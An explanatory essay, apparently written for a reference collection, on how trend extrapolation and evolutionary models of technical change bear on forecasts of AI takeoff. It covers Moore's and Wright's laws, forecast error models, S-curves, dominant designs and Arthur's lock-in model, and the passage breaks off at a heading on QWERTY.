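# Evolutionary models of technical change and trend extrapolation in forecasts of AI takeoff

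## What is the disagreement about?

Technological forecasting estimates how well a technology will perform, or what it will cost, in the future. In artificial intelligence the usual method is trend extrapolation, in which a forecaster plots the past values of some measure, fits a curve to them and extends it. Economists and historians of technology instead describe technical change with evolutionary models, in which engineers produce variants of a design, test them and keep the better ones. In these models, a technology's history includes failed lines of work, designs that persist because everyone has already adopted them (lock-in), and occasional changes of the whole approach (new technological paradigms). If the two descriptions lead to different expectations about AI, the difference matters for estimates of how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it,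 and how much warning anyone would get.

Some writers on AI also argue from the biological evolution of the human brain, asking whether the gap between apes and humans shows that intelligence can rise suddenly. Evolutionary models of technical change do not depend on the answer to this separate question.

### An invented example

Suppose the best seed-sorting machine handles 100 kilograms an hour in year 0. A new machine doubles the record every five years, so the record reaches 6,400 kilograms an hour in year 30. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the seven records lie on a straight line.

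A diagram of the designs branches instead of following a single line. The early machines used shaking sieves. Two firms tried spinning drums but gave up because the drums cracked the seed. By year 12 the sieves were clogging at high speed, and each improvement cost more than the last. Machines that separated seed with jets of air had existed since year 6. They were slower than sieves for years but eventually overtook them. Around year 22, the air jets were overtaken by machines with cameras, which pick out bad seeds one at a time. A chemical method attracted a good deal of money but failed.

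A forecaster who knows only the record will predict 12,800 kilograms for year 35, using a method that has worked for thirty years. Moore's law (steady improvement per year) and Wright's law (falling cost as cumulative production grows) are well-known rules of this type. Someone who knows the designs can explain why air jets replaced sieves and why the drums failed, but cannot get a figure for year 35 from the diagram. The diagram does give them a reason to ask about the cameras. If the cameras are close to their limit and nothing is ready to replace them, the record will stall. If some laboratory has a far better machine, the record could jump.

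The line on the chart stayed straight because a new design twice arrived in time, and the forecaster is betting that this will happen again. There is a decent case for that bet, because many more people start looking for an alternative when sieves begin to clog. The timing of the replacement is therefore not an accident, and the overall record may be steadier than the progress of any one design. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how far to trust this argument.

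### Measures, S-curves and discontinuities

A performance measure is the quantity the forecaster plots. For the sorting machine it was kilograms per hour, but it could also have been cost per tonne or the share of bad seeds the machine fails to remove. One of these can improve without the others, and a cheap machine can transform an industry even if it isn't the fastest.

Within a single design approach, improvement often follows an S-curve: slow, then fast, then slow again as a limit comes near. The standard formula is the logistic function,

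P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where P is performance at time t, L is the ceiling, k sets the pace, and t₀ is the inflection point, the moment when growth stops speeding up and P has reached half of L. Long before t₀ the curve is almost exactly an exponential. When performance stands at one-twentieth of the ceiling, the S-curve lies only 5 percent below the exponential that it resembles, and few measurements of technology are accurate enough to reveal that.

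*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) makes an argument of this sort about AI. It fits an S-curve to data on time horizons (the length of task that an AI completes half the time), which other researchers had read as exponential. The fitted inflection point falls on 6 June 2025. AI systems have kept improving quickly since then, so the fit is better evidence of how loosely a short record constrains the curve than of where AI is on it.

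A discontinuity is a single advance that puts a measure many years ahead of its previous trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the size of a discontinuity in years. In its worked example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That is a hundred years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The investigation classes discontinuities of ten to a hundred years as moderate and longer ones as large.

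How early a machine is depends on which trend one assumes. Suppose a seed sorter built in year 35 handles 51,200 kilograms an hour. Capacity has then doubled three times in the time it usually takes to double once, so the machine is ten years ahead of the exponential trend. Measured against a straight line through the last two records, which rises by 640 kilograms an hour each year, it is 65 years early. Real data have the same problem. When AI Impacts treated progress as linear or exponential, it counted eleven discontinuities of more than ten years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. It counted none when it fitted a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate rises over time.

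### Speed, continuity and predictability

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) collects more than ten ways to define it more precisely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last, with a fast takeoff taking minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic growth instead, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an unprecedented economic upheaval.

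People who argue about AI takeoff often conflate its speed, continuity and predictability. Speed is how steep the curve of AI progress is, continuity is whether the curve is free of jumps, and predictability is whether anyone could have drawn it in advance from what people knew at the time.

The speed of a takeoff and its continuity are separate properties. Suppose an index of AI ability starts at 100 and doubles every month. It rises by about 2.3 percent a day, without any sudden jump, and reaches 409,600 after a year. Suppose a second index stays at 100 until one night in its fifth year, when it jumps to 200 and stays there for the rest of the decade. It gains as much in ten years as the first index gained in its first month. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) makes the general point that a takeoff can be fast and still continue earlier trends. The blog essay *Davidson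 on takeoff speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the one beside it but the slope is too steep for anyone to want to ski down. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated in 2023 that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

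Calling smooth takeoffs "slow" adds to the confusion. According to *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date than a sharp one, because developers would be using AI to improve AI throughout rather than only towards the end.

Predictability is the property that writers overlook most often. The textbook chapter *Takeoff*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, treats continuity as a measure of surprise, which conflates it with predictability. But a curve can surprise people without jumping. Barnett points out that technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so anyone extending the eighteenth-century rate would have been badly wrong, even if each year's gain was modest. A jump can also be predictable. When a large bridge opens, the record for the longest span may rise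 in one day by as much as it had over previous decades, although the engineers have known the new figure for years.

Extrapolation can fail even on a smooth curve if the growth rate gradually changes. An engineer who has seen the plans for a technology can foresee a jump that could not be predicted from past data.

### Four shapes, and how much warning each gives

AI could improve exponentially, by the same percentage every year. Or that percentage could rise over time, most obviously because AI takes over more of the research. Progress could also plateau as current methods approach a limit or as chips and data run short. Or it could alternate between plateaus and jumps, stalling until somebody finds a new approach that starts well above the old one.

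Official forecasts mostly discuss the smoother possibilities. The *International AI safety report 2026*, in the Australian Government's summary, says that progress between now and 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, sorts its five scenarios into the same three groups and does not assign them probabilities. The fourth shape appears briefly at the end of its slowest scenario, "Slow Burn", in which progress slows after 2028. Looking towards 2040, the office says a slowdown could leave institutions more exposed to surprise if developers then found a new type of model.

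A numerical example shows why the shape of the growth path matters. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous when an index reaches 1,024 times its present value, ten doublings away, and governments start to prepare when the index reaches one-eighth of that level. On the steady path, each doubling takes a year. On the accelerating path, the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before.

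| Shape | Time until the danger level | Time left once preparation starts |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 10 years | 3 years |
| Accelerating curve | about 4½ years | about 6 months |
| Plateau below the danger level | not reached while the plateau lasts | no deadline |
| Plateaus broken by jumps | depends on the next breakthrough | possibly none |

The accelerating path has no jumps, but its second thousandfold gain takes less than six months. Nothing could grow this way forever, because infinitely many doublings would take only five years in total. The two growing paths look much alike at first. After about 22 months, the accelerating index has reached 4 and the steady one about 3.5, and noise in test scores could easily hide that gap.

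If progress instead comes in plateaus and jumps, a single advance can carry the index past the alarm level and the danger level together. During a long plateau, people may also decide that the alarm is unnecessary. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends. They add that annual assessments would come too late if transformative abilities emerged in the late 2020s.

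Warning also helps with safety testing. CeSIA argues that if each generation of AI is only a little stronger than the last, developers can test safety measures on the weaker system and have some confidence that they will still work on its successor. After a large jump, developers have much less reason for that confidence.

### Agreement on dates, disagreement on takeoff

People now disagree more about how AI progress will unfold than about when human-level AI will arrive. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that a decade ago people argued over whether human-level AI was twenty years away or more than a century. She observes that even people who are relaxed about catastrophic risk now often expect human-level AI within five or ten years, and suspects that their remaining disagreement with people who are worried is about takeoff.

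Cotra holds the date fixed by supposing that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. The question is then how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields will make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves its own software and becomes vastly superhuman within months, and centuries' worth of progress in physical technology follows in months or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs automated factories and chip production, so the change takes years and there are visible signs beforehand. Cotra thinks many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, with AI speeding up research modestly or only keeping it from slowing down. The answer matters because if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, one country could impose its will on the rest.

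This is Cotra's reading of the debate and is not based on a survey. Cotra also concedes that dates and takeoff speed are not independent, since people who expect a slower takeoff will usually expect it to start later, and that people with the very shortest forecasts tend to have a milder sort of AI in mind. Cotra adds that how abrupt a takeoff looks depends on what is measured. On the fast view, people outside the AI companies would see a jump, because a chart of physical technology would rise almost vertically after 2028, while people inside them would see AI's own cognitive abilities rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029.

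Informed people differ widely about what happens after 2028. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the leading disputes about AI more to contrasting beliefs about how technology has changed in the past than to technical facts about AI. Its clearest example is a long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but argues that because each builds on its predecessors, the successive S-curves add up to exponential growth overall. Modis replies that the overall curve is also an S-curve, seen from somewhere near its middle. Both can cite the same history as evidence. Modis's method has also produced errors. An S-curve fitted in 2005 put the eventual share of internet users at about 72 percent, but the share in the United States is now around 92 percent.

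Fisher and Severini reduce the choice to whether bottlenecks or innovations multiply faster. If bottlenecks do, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth stays roughly proportional. If innovations do, each makes the next one easier and progress keeps accelerating. This helps sort opinions, but it leaves out plateaus broken by jumps, which depend on when a particular bottleneck is overcome and how much progress it was holding back.

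However, they go too far in claiming that the proposed answers cannot be scientifically proven. Nobody can prove today what AI will do in 2035, but chips, aircraft and power stations have long records of both performance and abandoned designs. Anyone can use these to check how often a new design arrived in time to continue the trend.

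## How does trend extrapolation work, and how accurate is it?

Moore's law began as an observation about the number of transistors on a chip, but forecasters now apply the same arithmetic to beer, aluminium and electricity. Under the generalised Moore's law, a technology's cost changes by a constant percentage each year:

C(t) = C₀ e^(−mt)

Here C(t) is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit in year t, C₀ is the cost in year 0, and m is the annual rate of decline. If m is 0.1, cost falls about 9.5 percent a year and halves in about seven years. For a measure that should rise, such as speed, the minus sign becomes a plus.

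Wright's law uses experience instead of the calendar. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by the same fraction each time the total number built doubled. As a formula for cost, this is

C = B X^(−a)

where X is cumulative production (everything made so far) and B is a constant. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−a), so an exponent of 0.32 means a 20 percent fall per doubling. Early studies often arrived at about 20 percent, which Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, put down to a biased sample. Among the products for which they have costs or prices, the exponents run from 0.07 for wind turbines, a fall of about 5 percent per doubling, to 1.7 for isopropyl alcohol, a fall of about 69 percent. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*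 (2026) draws a parallel with large language models, whose developers plan training runs from a similar curve, with the amount of text taking the place of the number of aircraft.

### Why the two laws usually agree

The technology researcher Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws coincide when production grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production grows at rate g, so that X(t) = X₀e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

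C(t) = B (X₀e^(gt))^(−a) = B X₀^(−a) · e^(−agt)

Since B X₀^(−a) is a constant, this is the generalised Moore's law with m = ag. The identity holds closely for beer, for example. In the data that Lafond and colleagues use, cumulative beer production grew at about 14.6 percent a year and the Wright exponent was 0.235. Multiplying them gives a predicted cost decline of 3.4 percent a year, and the actual decline was 3.6 percent.

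The algebra also works in reverse, so a good fit to Wright's law is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose laboratory research cuts the cost of a chemical by 5 percent a year, regardless of how much the factories produce, while production grows by 10 percent a year. A plot of cost against cumulative production will show a clean Wright curve with an exponent of about 0.5, and an analyst could easily conclude, wrongly, that making more of the chemical had made it cheaper.

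We can distinguish the two laws only when production grows irregularly, and cumulative totals smooth out most irregularities. For beer, the standard deviation of the growth rate was about nine percentage points for annual production but under two for cumulative production.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production growth changes pace. If a product has a Wright exponent of 0.3 and its cumulative production has been growing at a rate of 0.3 a year, both laws imply that its cost falls at a rate of 0.09 a year. If production growth then drops to 0.1, the cost falls over the next ten years by 59 percent under Moore's law but by only 26 percent under Wright's. A forecast by date therefore implicitly assumes a growth rate for production, or for whatever effort lies behind the progress.

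### Testing rival formulas on the past

For decades people used these formulas without systematically checking how well they forecast. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas using annual costs and production for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with records of 10 to 39 years. It tested them by hindcasting, which means picking a past year, fitting each formula only to earlier data, forecasting the later years and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Repeating this for every possible starting year produced 37,745 forecast errors, many of them overlapping.

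In the table, q is annual production, X is cumulative production, and a, m and s are constants fitted separately for each formula.

| Formula | Cost is proportional to | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | X^(−a) | best overall |
| Moore | e^(−mt) | close behind, weaker at long range |
| Lagged Wright | (X − q)^(−a) | much like Wright |
| Goddard | q^(−s) | worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | q^(−s) (X − q)^(−a) | worse at long range |
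| Nordhaus | e^(−mt) X^(−a) | good fit to the past, bad forecasts |

Nordhaus's formula, which combines Moore's and Wright's laws, did so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final ranking. Its extra flexibility led to overfitting, meaning that it followed chance patterns in the old data that did not recur. Goddard's formula, which attributes falling costs to the scale of current production, did almost as well as the others. This suggests that larger factories account for a good part of the fall in cost, and accumulated learning for only some of it.

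Wright's law ranked narrowly first, but its advantage is smaller in practice because it predicts cost from cumulative production, so anyone who wants a cost for 2035 must first forecast production. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, with beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium among the easiest to forecast. Overall, a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty.

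One might object that analysts choose the measure after seeing which one gives a tidy line. Nagy and colleagues limited this freedom by using cost per unit for every technology, but they included only products that had kept the same functional unit for at least ten years, which excludes any technology whose purpose changed. Even when the unit stays constant, the product can change greatly. For example, a transistor in a modern chip is very different from an early one sold separately. Poor units mostly add noise and make forecasting harder, so better data might well improve the results. This reasoning applies to random measurement error, but not to cases where people stop publishing a figure once it stops improving.

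### How large should the errors be?

A forecast of "one-tenth of today's cost in ten years" is of little use without some idea of how wrong it could be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, supply this by treating progress as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of cost, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The shock nₜ is random, with a standard deviation of K. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate. Fitting a straight line through all the data instead treats a bad year as having no effect on the next.

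The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to get an estimate of the drift, μ̂, and projects it forward from the latest value. After τ years the forecast error is

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (sum of τ future shocks)

and its variance is

K² (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket comes from future shocks, which are independent, so each year adds K² to the variance. The τ²/m comes from estimating the drift as the average of m past changes. That average has a variance of K²/m, and an error in the slope grows in proportion to the horizon, which multiplies its variance by τ². Uncertainty about the drift adds more variance than the future shocks once the forecast horizon is longer than the historical record.

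Suppose the yearly noise K is 0.2, the record contains five yearly changes (six annual figures) and the forecast is for ten years ahead. The standard error is

0.2 × √(10 + 100/5) = 0.2 × √30 ≈ 1.1

Because these are logarithms, an error of 1.1 means the true cost could easily be about three times the forecast or a third of it. With twenty yearly changes, that factor of three falls to 2.2. It would still be 1.9 if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

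In practice the errors are larger. Five changes are a poor guide to the noise as well as to the drift, and this multiplies the expected squared error, relative to the estimated noise, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5. Good years also tend to follow good years, and bad years bad ones. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

nₜ = vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

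where vₜ is the new shock and θ is the share that carries over. They set θ at 0.63. The carry-over alone raises the standard error in the example from 1.1 to 1.4, a factor of four. Without it, the model predicts squared errors only about half as large as the real ones, and the data strongly reject it.

The value of 0.63 is somewhat suspect because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the errors they were trying to explain. Averaging estimates from the separate technologies gives only about 0.25, which fails their test of the error distribution. But with only this one adjustable number, the model fit the errors well across twenty different horizons.

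They tested this on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each from six annual figures. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies. Using longer records, of up to sixteen yearly changes, reduced the errors by about the expected amount, so rates of progress were fairly stable. Beyond about eleven years, there are signs that technologies improved more slowly than forecast, as they would if they followed S-curves that were starting to level off, but the data at that range are thin.

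Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have noisier costs. Yearly noise of 0.2 is typical of a technology whose cost falls at a rate of about 0.24 a year. The central ten-year forecast for such a technology is an elevenfold fall in cost, but one standard error either way, using the larger figure of 1.4, gives a range from less than threefold to about 45-fold. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that the cost will fall, but has little idea by how much.

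### Survivors and missing breaks

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not improved by a statistically significant amount. The 13 included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, as well as crude oil, corn and gas-fired power. They judged each technology on its whole record, including the years that the hindcasts were meant to predict. A forecaster who had only the first six data points would not have known which technologies to remove. The remaining sample therefore probably understates how often an apparent trend stops or reverses.

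To check that the results did not depend on particular technologies, Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis on randomly chosen halves of the sample, and the results changed little. This check does not rule out survivorship bias, because every half is drawn from the same set of surviving technologies. Lafond and colleagues, who work with nearly the same data, warn of a "strong sample bias". The series come from published studies of falling costs, which are unlikely to include a product that failed after three years. Chemicals also dominate the sample, making up 39 of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's classification, which counts metals such as aluminium as chemicals. Much of the chemical data comes from a Boston Consulting Group book published in 1972.

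How much this matters depends on what is being forecast. Other established products are a sensible comparison when forecasting the price of an established industrial chemical. But a forecaster studying a young technology that has had a few good years would also want to know how many technologies with similar starts failed, which these data can't show.

The equation also has no term for a change of technological paradigm. Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break, and they left the breaks in the data, so the measured errors include their effects. They also looked for an excess of extremely large errors, which occasional severe shocks would cause, and found little evidence of one.

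This is good evidence against frequent large jumps in cost, but much weaker evidence about rare ones, because the 53 series contain only about 1,000 annual figures in total. If each technology had a break once a century on average, the whole collection would contain about ten. A smooth cost series can also hide a change of method, as the seed-sorting record did. For example, a series for ethylene tracks the cost per tonne, whichever process the factory uses.

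### A distribution of outcomes, without a cause

Farmer and Lafond give probabilities for a range of outcomes, such as a 5 percent chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. They present the method as a benchmark and expect that adding data on research, patents and production would improve it. They also want forecasters to use it alongside expert judgement, which has a poor record. For several decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

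They call it a bold assumption that every technology follows the same kind of random process, and they do not claim to have found a law that technologies must obey. The model also does not explain why hard drives improve faster than beer. Their evidence is almost all about costs, so applying the error formula to AI test scores or time horizons may be reasonable, but it goes beyond what they tested.

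Wright's law links falling costs to cumulative production, a possible cause of the decline. Lafond and colleagues turned it into a forecast with error margins and tested it on 51 products. Even with the true future production figures, it did only slightly better than Moore's law, and the two usually erred in the same direction. The researchers stress that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but the causal relationship is not. Cheaper goods sell in larger quantities, so falling costs may be driving production. Lafond and colleagues also cite Funk and Magee, who found substantial improvements in technologies that had barely entered production.

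The direction of causation between production and costs may not matter much for a business-as-usual forecast. But a government considering a subsidy needs to know it, because buying more of a product will speed up progress only if production reduces costs.

### What later work has added

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of this research at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) still describe Moore's and Wright's laws as the two best statistical methods for forecasting average global costs from historical data, after tests on about 60 technologies. They say that which of the two to use is an open question, and that overfitting has spoiled many other forecasts.

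They also show how a trend can mislead when a cost has several parts. Suppose one part, M, falls exponentially while another, J, stays constant:

C(t) = M e^(−mt) + J

The total looks exponential while M is much larger than J, then flattens out and approaches J as M shrinks. The cost of onshore wind power appears to be flattening in this way. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4 percent a year since 1980, but the remaining investment costs, which include installation and permits, have not fallen in nearly three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind electricity to approach a floor of about 35 dollars per megawatt-hour. A forecaster who extrapolated only the total cost would probably miss this floor.

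Forecasters can also see limits that aren't there. *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (Baumgärtner, 2025) re-examines models that had predicted limits to the spread of solar and wind power, and finds that many of the results were not robust. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) finds that the standard ways of fitting an S-curve tend to put its ceiling too low, which is a systematic source of such mistakes. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) has since provided S-curve forecasts with tested error margins. The margins are wide. The 90 percent interval for annual solar output in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) argues that S-curves are best treated as empirical regularities, and that careless use can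 make a messy and politically contested process look inevitable.

These S-curve studies concern how widely people adopt a technology, and its performance may behave differently. The institute, INET Oxford, now plans to study both for AI. If S-curve fits also underestimate the ceiling on performance, that would help explain why the fit to AI time horizons put the inflection point in June 2025. The inflection point lies at half the ceiling, so a fit with too low a ceiling puts it too early.

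## How do evolutionary models explain technical change?

Evolutionary models are based on a process that the psychologist Donald Campbell called "blind variation and selective retention" in a 1960 paper on creative thought. By "blind", Campbell meant that nobody can tell beforehand which variants will work, though the variants need not be random. A chemist who tests only close relatives of a known drug is still varying blindly, because the chemist does not know which ones will work. Campbell argued that all discovery must involve blind variation at some point, since a person who already knew which variant would work would have nothing left to discover.

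### Firms that follow routines

Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, model firms as following routines, meaning settled ways of producing, pricing, hiring and doing research. In standard economic theory, by contrast, a firm surveys every available technique and chooses the most profitable. Much of a routine is tacit, meaning that staff can carry it out but could not write it all down, so rivals find it hard to copy exactly. A firm keeps its routines while profits are acceptable. When results disappoint, its managers search for something better, usually close to what they already do, and what they find depends partly on luck. Profitable firms then expand and unprofitable ones shrink, so the better routines come to account for more of the industry's output.

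This process can lower an industry's average cost even if nobody invents anything. Suppose two firms each make 100 units a year and sell them at 10 dollars. Firm A spends 8 dollars a unit, reinvests its profit and grows by 20 percent a year. Firm B spends 10 dollars a unit, so it breaks even and stays the same size. The average cost of a unit starts at 9 dollars and falls to 8.57 after five years and 8.28 after ten. It cannot fall below 8 dollars until somebody finds a new technique.

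Firm A's market share in this example follows the logistic curve exactly. Biologists use the same mathematics for competing populations, and Devezas (2005), in *Evolutionary Theory of Technological Change*, traces how forecasters began using it in the 1970s to describe one technology replacing another. Selection between two fixed alternatives should therefore produce an S-curve of adoption.

Nelson and Winter also simulated a whole economy of such firms, and its totals for output, capital and wages resembled those of the United States between 1909 and 1949. Standard growth theory fits the same figures, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that firms behave this way. But the simulation shows that a model with luck, local search and failing firms can produce an ordinary aggregate trend.

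### Paradigms and trajectories

Nelson and Winter's firms search near their existing routines. In 1982, the economist Giovanni Dosi explained what counts as near with the idea of a technological paradigm, which he adapted from Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists work. A paradigm is a shared model of the technology together with the problems that engineers consider worth solving. For the microprocessor, the problems are how to make it faster and smaller. The resulting path of improvement is called a trajectory.

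Dosi argued against two explanations of technical progress that were common at the time. In one, demand pulls technology along. STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* summarises Dosi's complaint that this reduces progress to choosing from a list of existing technologies. In the other, science pushes technology forward, and economic conditions hardly matter. Dosi held that scientific and economic conditions interact to influence which paradigm takes hold, and that the paradigm then guides engineers' work.

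A paradigm speeds up progress by concentrating effort, but it also keeps people from noticing alternatives outside it. In the seed-sorting example, engineers who thought of sorting as sieving would have worked on better mesh and stronger shakers, not on cameras. The concept is hard to use in forecasting because analysts usually decide in hindsight where one paradigm ended and another began. Someone in year 10 of that history could reasonably have called the air jet either a new paradigm or an inferior kind of sieve.

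### The cycle of breakthroughs and dominant designs

The management researchers Anderson and Tushman looked for such changes in the records of whole industries. Their first study, in 1986, covered airlines, cement and minicomputers. They tracked the annual carrying capacity of the most capable airliner, the daily output of the largest cement kiln, and the speed of the fastest minicomputer's processor. Long stretches of small gains alternated with a few large jumps. After a jump, sales tended to grow faster and analysts found them harder to forecast.

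They distinguished breakthroughs that build on existing firms' skills from breakthroughs that make those skills obsolete. After the second kind, they expected newcomers to enter and established firms to fail, and the data supported this. AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments* points out that the airline data contained no breakthroughs of the second kind, so only the cement and minicomputer data support this part of the theory.

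The second study, in 1990, replaced airlines with glass. It followed cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. It described a repeating cycle in which a breakthrough starts an "era of ferment", when firms try many competing versions. One version becomes the dominant design, and small improvements follow until the next breakthrough. Anderson and Tushman call the breakthrough a discontinuity, but unlike AI Impacts, they do not measure it in years of earlier progress.

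Where patents were not a major factor, a single design usually became dominant. It was never the original breakthrough, and it performed worse than the best available design when it became dominant. Sales always peaked after a dominant design emerged. Most of the technical progress in the three industries came during the eras of ferment.

That last result may depend on how the periods are divided. *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design*, a summary of the 1990 paper, gives the hypothesis as most improvement occurring outside the era of incremental change. This would include the breakthrough itself, which could account for much of the total if the initial jump was large. It is also somewhat circular to pick out the largest jumps and then observe that improvements were smaller in the years between them. Murmann and Frenken (2006) reviewed the wider research on dominant designs and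 concluded that researchers had to solve conceptual and empirical problems before anyone could say precisely how such designs change innovation.

A more practical difficulty for forecasters is that researchers often recognise a dominant design only in retrospect, for example once it has more than half the market. While versions are still competing, they may not be able to tell whether a promising one will win.

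### Cheap tests in place of real ones

Engineers reject most variants on paper, on a test bench or in a simulation, before they reach a market. Campbell called this vicarious selection, meaning that an easier test stands in for the real one. Eyesight does the same for an animal by letting it detect a wall without walking into it.

The aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti applied Campbell's scheme to engineering in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). One of his cases is a series of propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford between 1916 and 1926. Designers could not yet work out from theory which propeller would suit a particular aeroplane, so Durand and Lesley varied the shape of model propellers step by step and measured each one in a wind tunnel. Designers could then choose from the results without building and flying every candidate.

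Suppose that one new wing design in a hundred is an improvement, and that a wind tunnel passes 90 percent of the good designs and 5 percent of the bad ones. A company that tests 1,000 designs in the tunnel will have just under 60 left, nine of them good. It will have missed one good design and avoided building more than 900 aircraft. The tunnel reduces the number of designs the company has to test-fly for each success from about a hundred to six or seven.

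Vicarious selection can multiply the number of variants tried without adding real-world trials, but its results are only as reliable as the cheap test. Air does not flow around a small model exactly as it does around a full-sized wing, so designers who rely on the wind tunnel will sometimes choose a wing that does well only there. Once cheap tests are plentiful, the test flights still needed are likely to limit how fast designs improve.

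### How early chance can pick a winner

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that selection need not favour the better design when a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Adoption may have this effect because producers learn from experience, or because users benefit from having the same system as everyone else.

In Arthur's model, two technologies compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B, and each chooses the technology that has the higher payoff when they arrive. The payoffs below are from Puffert's version in *Path Dependence*, where a and b are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B.

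| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Leans towards A | 10 + 0.1a | 8 + 0.1b |
| Leans towards B | 8 + 0.1a | 10 + 0.1b |

At the start, people follow their own preferences. Someone who leans towards B will switch to A when

8 + 0.1a > 10 + 0.1b, or a − b > 20

Once either A or B is 21 adopters ahead, everyone chooses it and its lead can only grow. Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each new adopter, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin (assuming that people who are exactly undecided stick with their preference). *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* therefore treats the contest as the gambler's ruin problem from probability theory. Lock-in takes 21², or 441, adopters on average. If A is ahead by d, its chance of winning is (d + 21)/42, so a lead of seven gives it a two-thirds chance.

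An observer who knows everyone's preferences and payoffs still cannot predict which technology will win, because the outcome depends on the order in which adopters arrive. Arthur's 1983 version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, contrasts this with technologies whose payoffs fall as more people use them, such as hydroelectric power once the best dam sites are taken. With these technologies, an early lead corrects itself, and the market settles near an even split.

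Chance has this much influence only because the two sides are evenly matched. If 55 percent of adopters lean towards A, it wins more than 98 percent of the time. Early accidents matter more when returns rise strongly. If each adoption adds 0.5 to the payoff, a lead of five is decisive, and A wins only 73 percent of the time with the same majority, because B has more chance of gaining a decisive lead early on.

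Neither outcome is a mistake in this version of the model, since A and B are equally good. Arthur used different payoffs to show how a market could settle on the worse technology. Suppose A yields 10 + 0.1a for everyone and B yields 4 + 0.3b, where a and b are the numbers of previous adopters. The first adopter takes A, which makes A still better for the second, and nobody ever tries B. After 90 adoptions A yields 19, but B would have yielded 31 if those people had adopted it instead. A small subsidy for B would not help by then, because B has no users and still yields only 4.

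The people in this example see their technology improve steadily from 10 to 19 and cannot tell from that record what they have missed, so a smooth trend is compatible with lock-in. Arthur suspected that many abandoned technologies would have done as well as the winners, or better, with the same amount of development, and suggested the steam car as one. Such claims are hard to check because the abandoned technologies never received that development.

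### The argument over QWERTY

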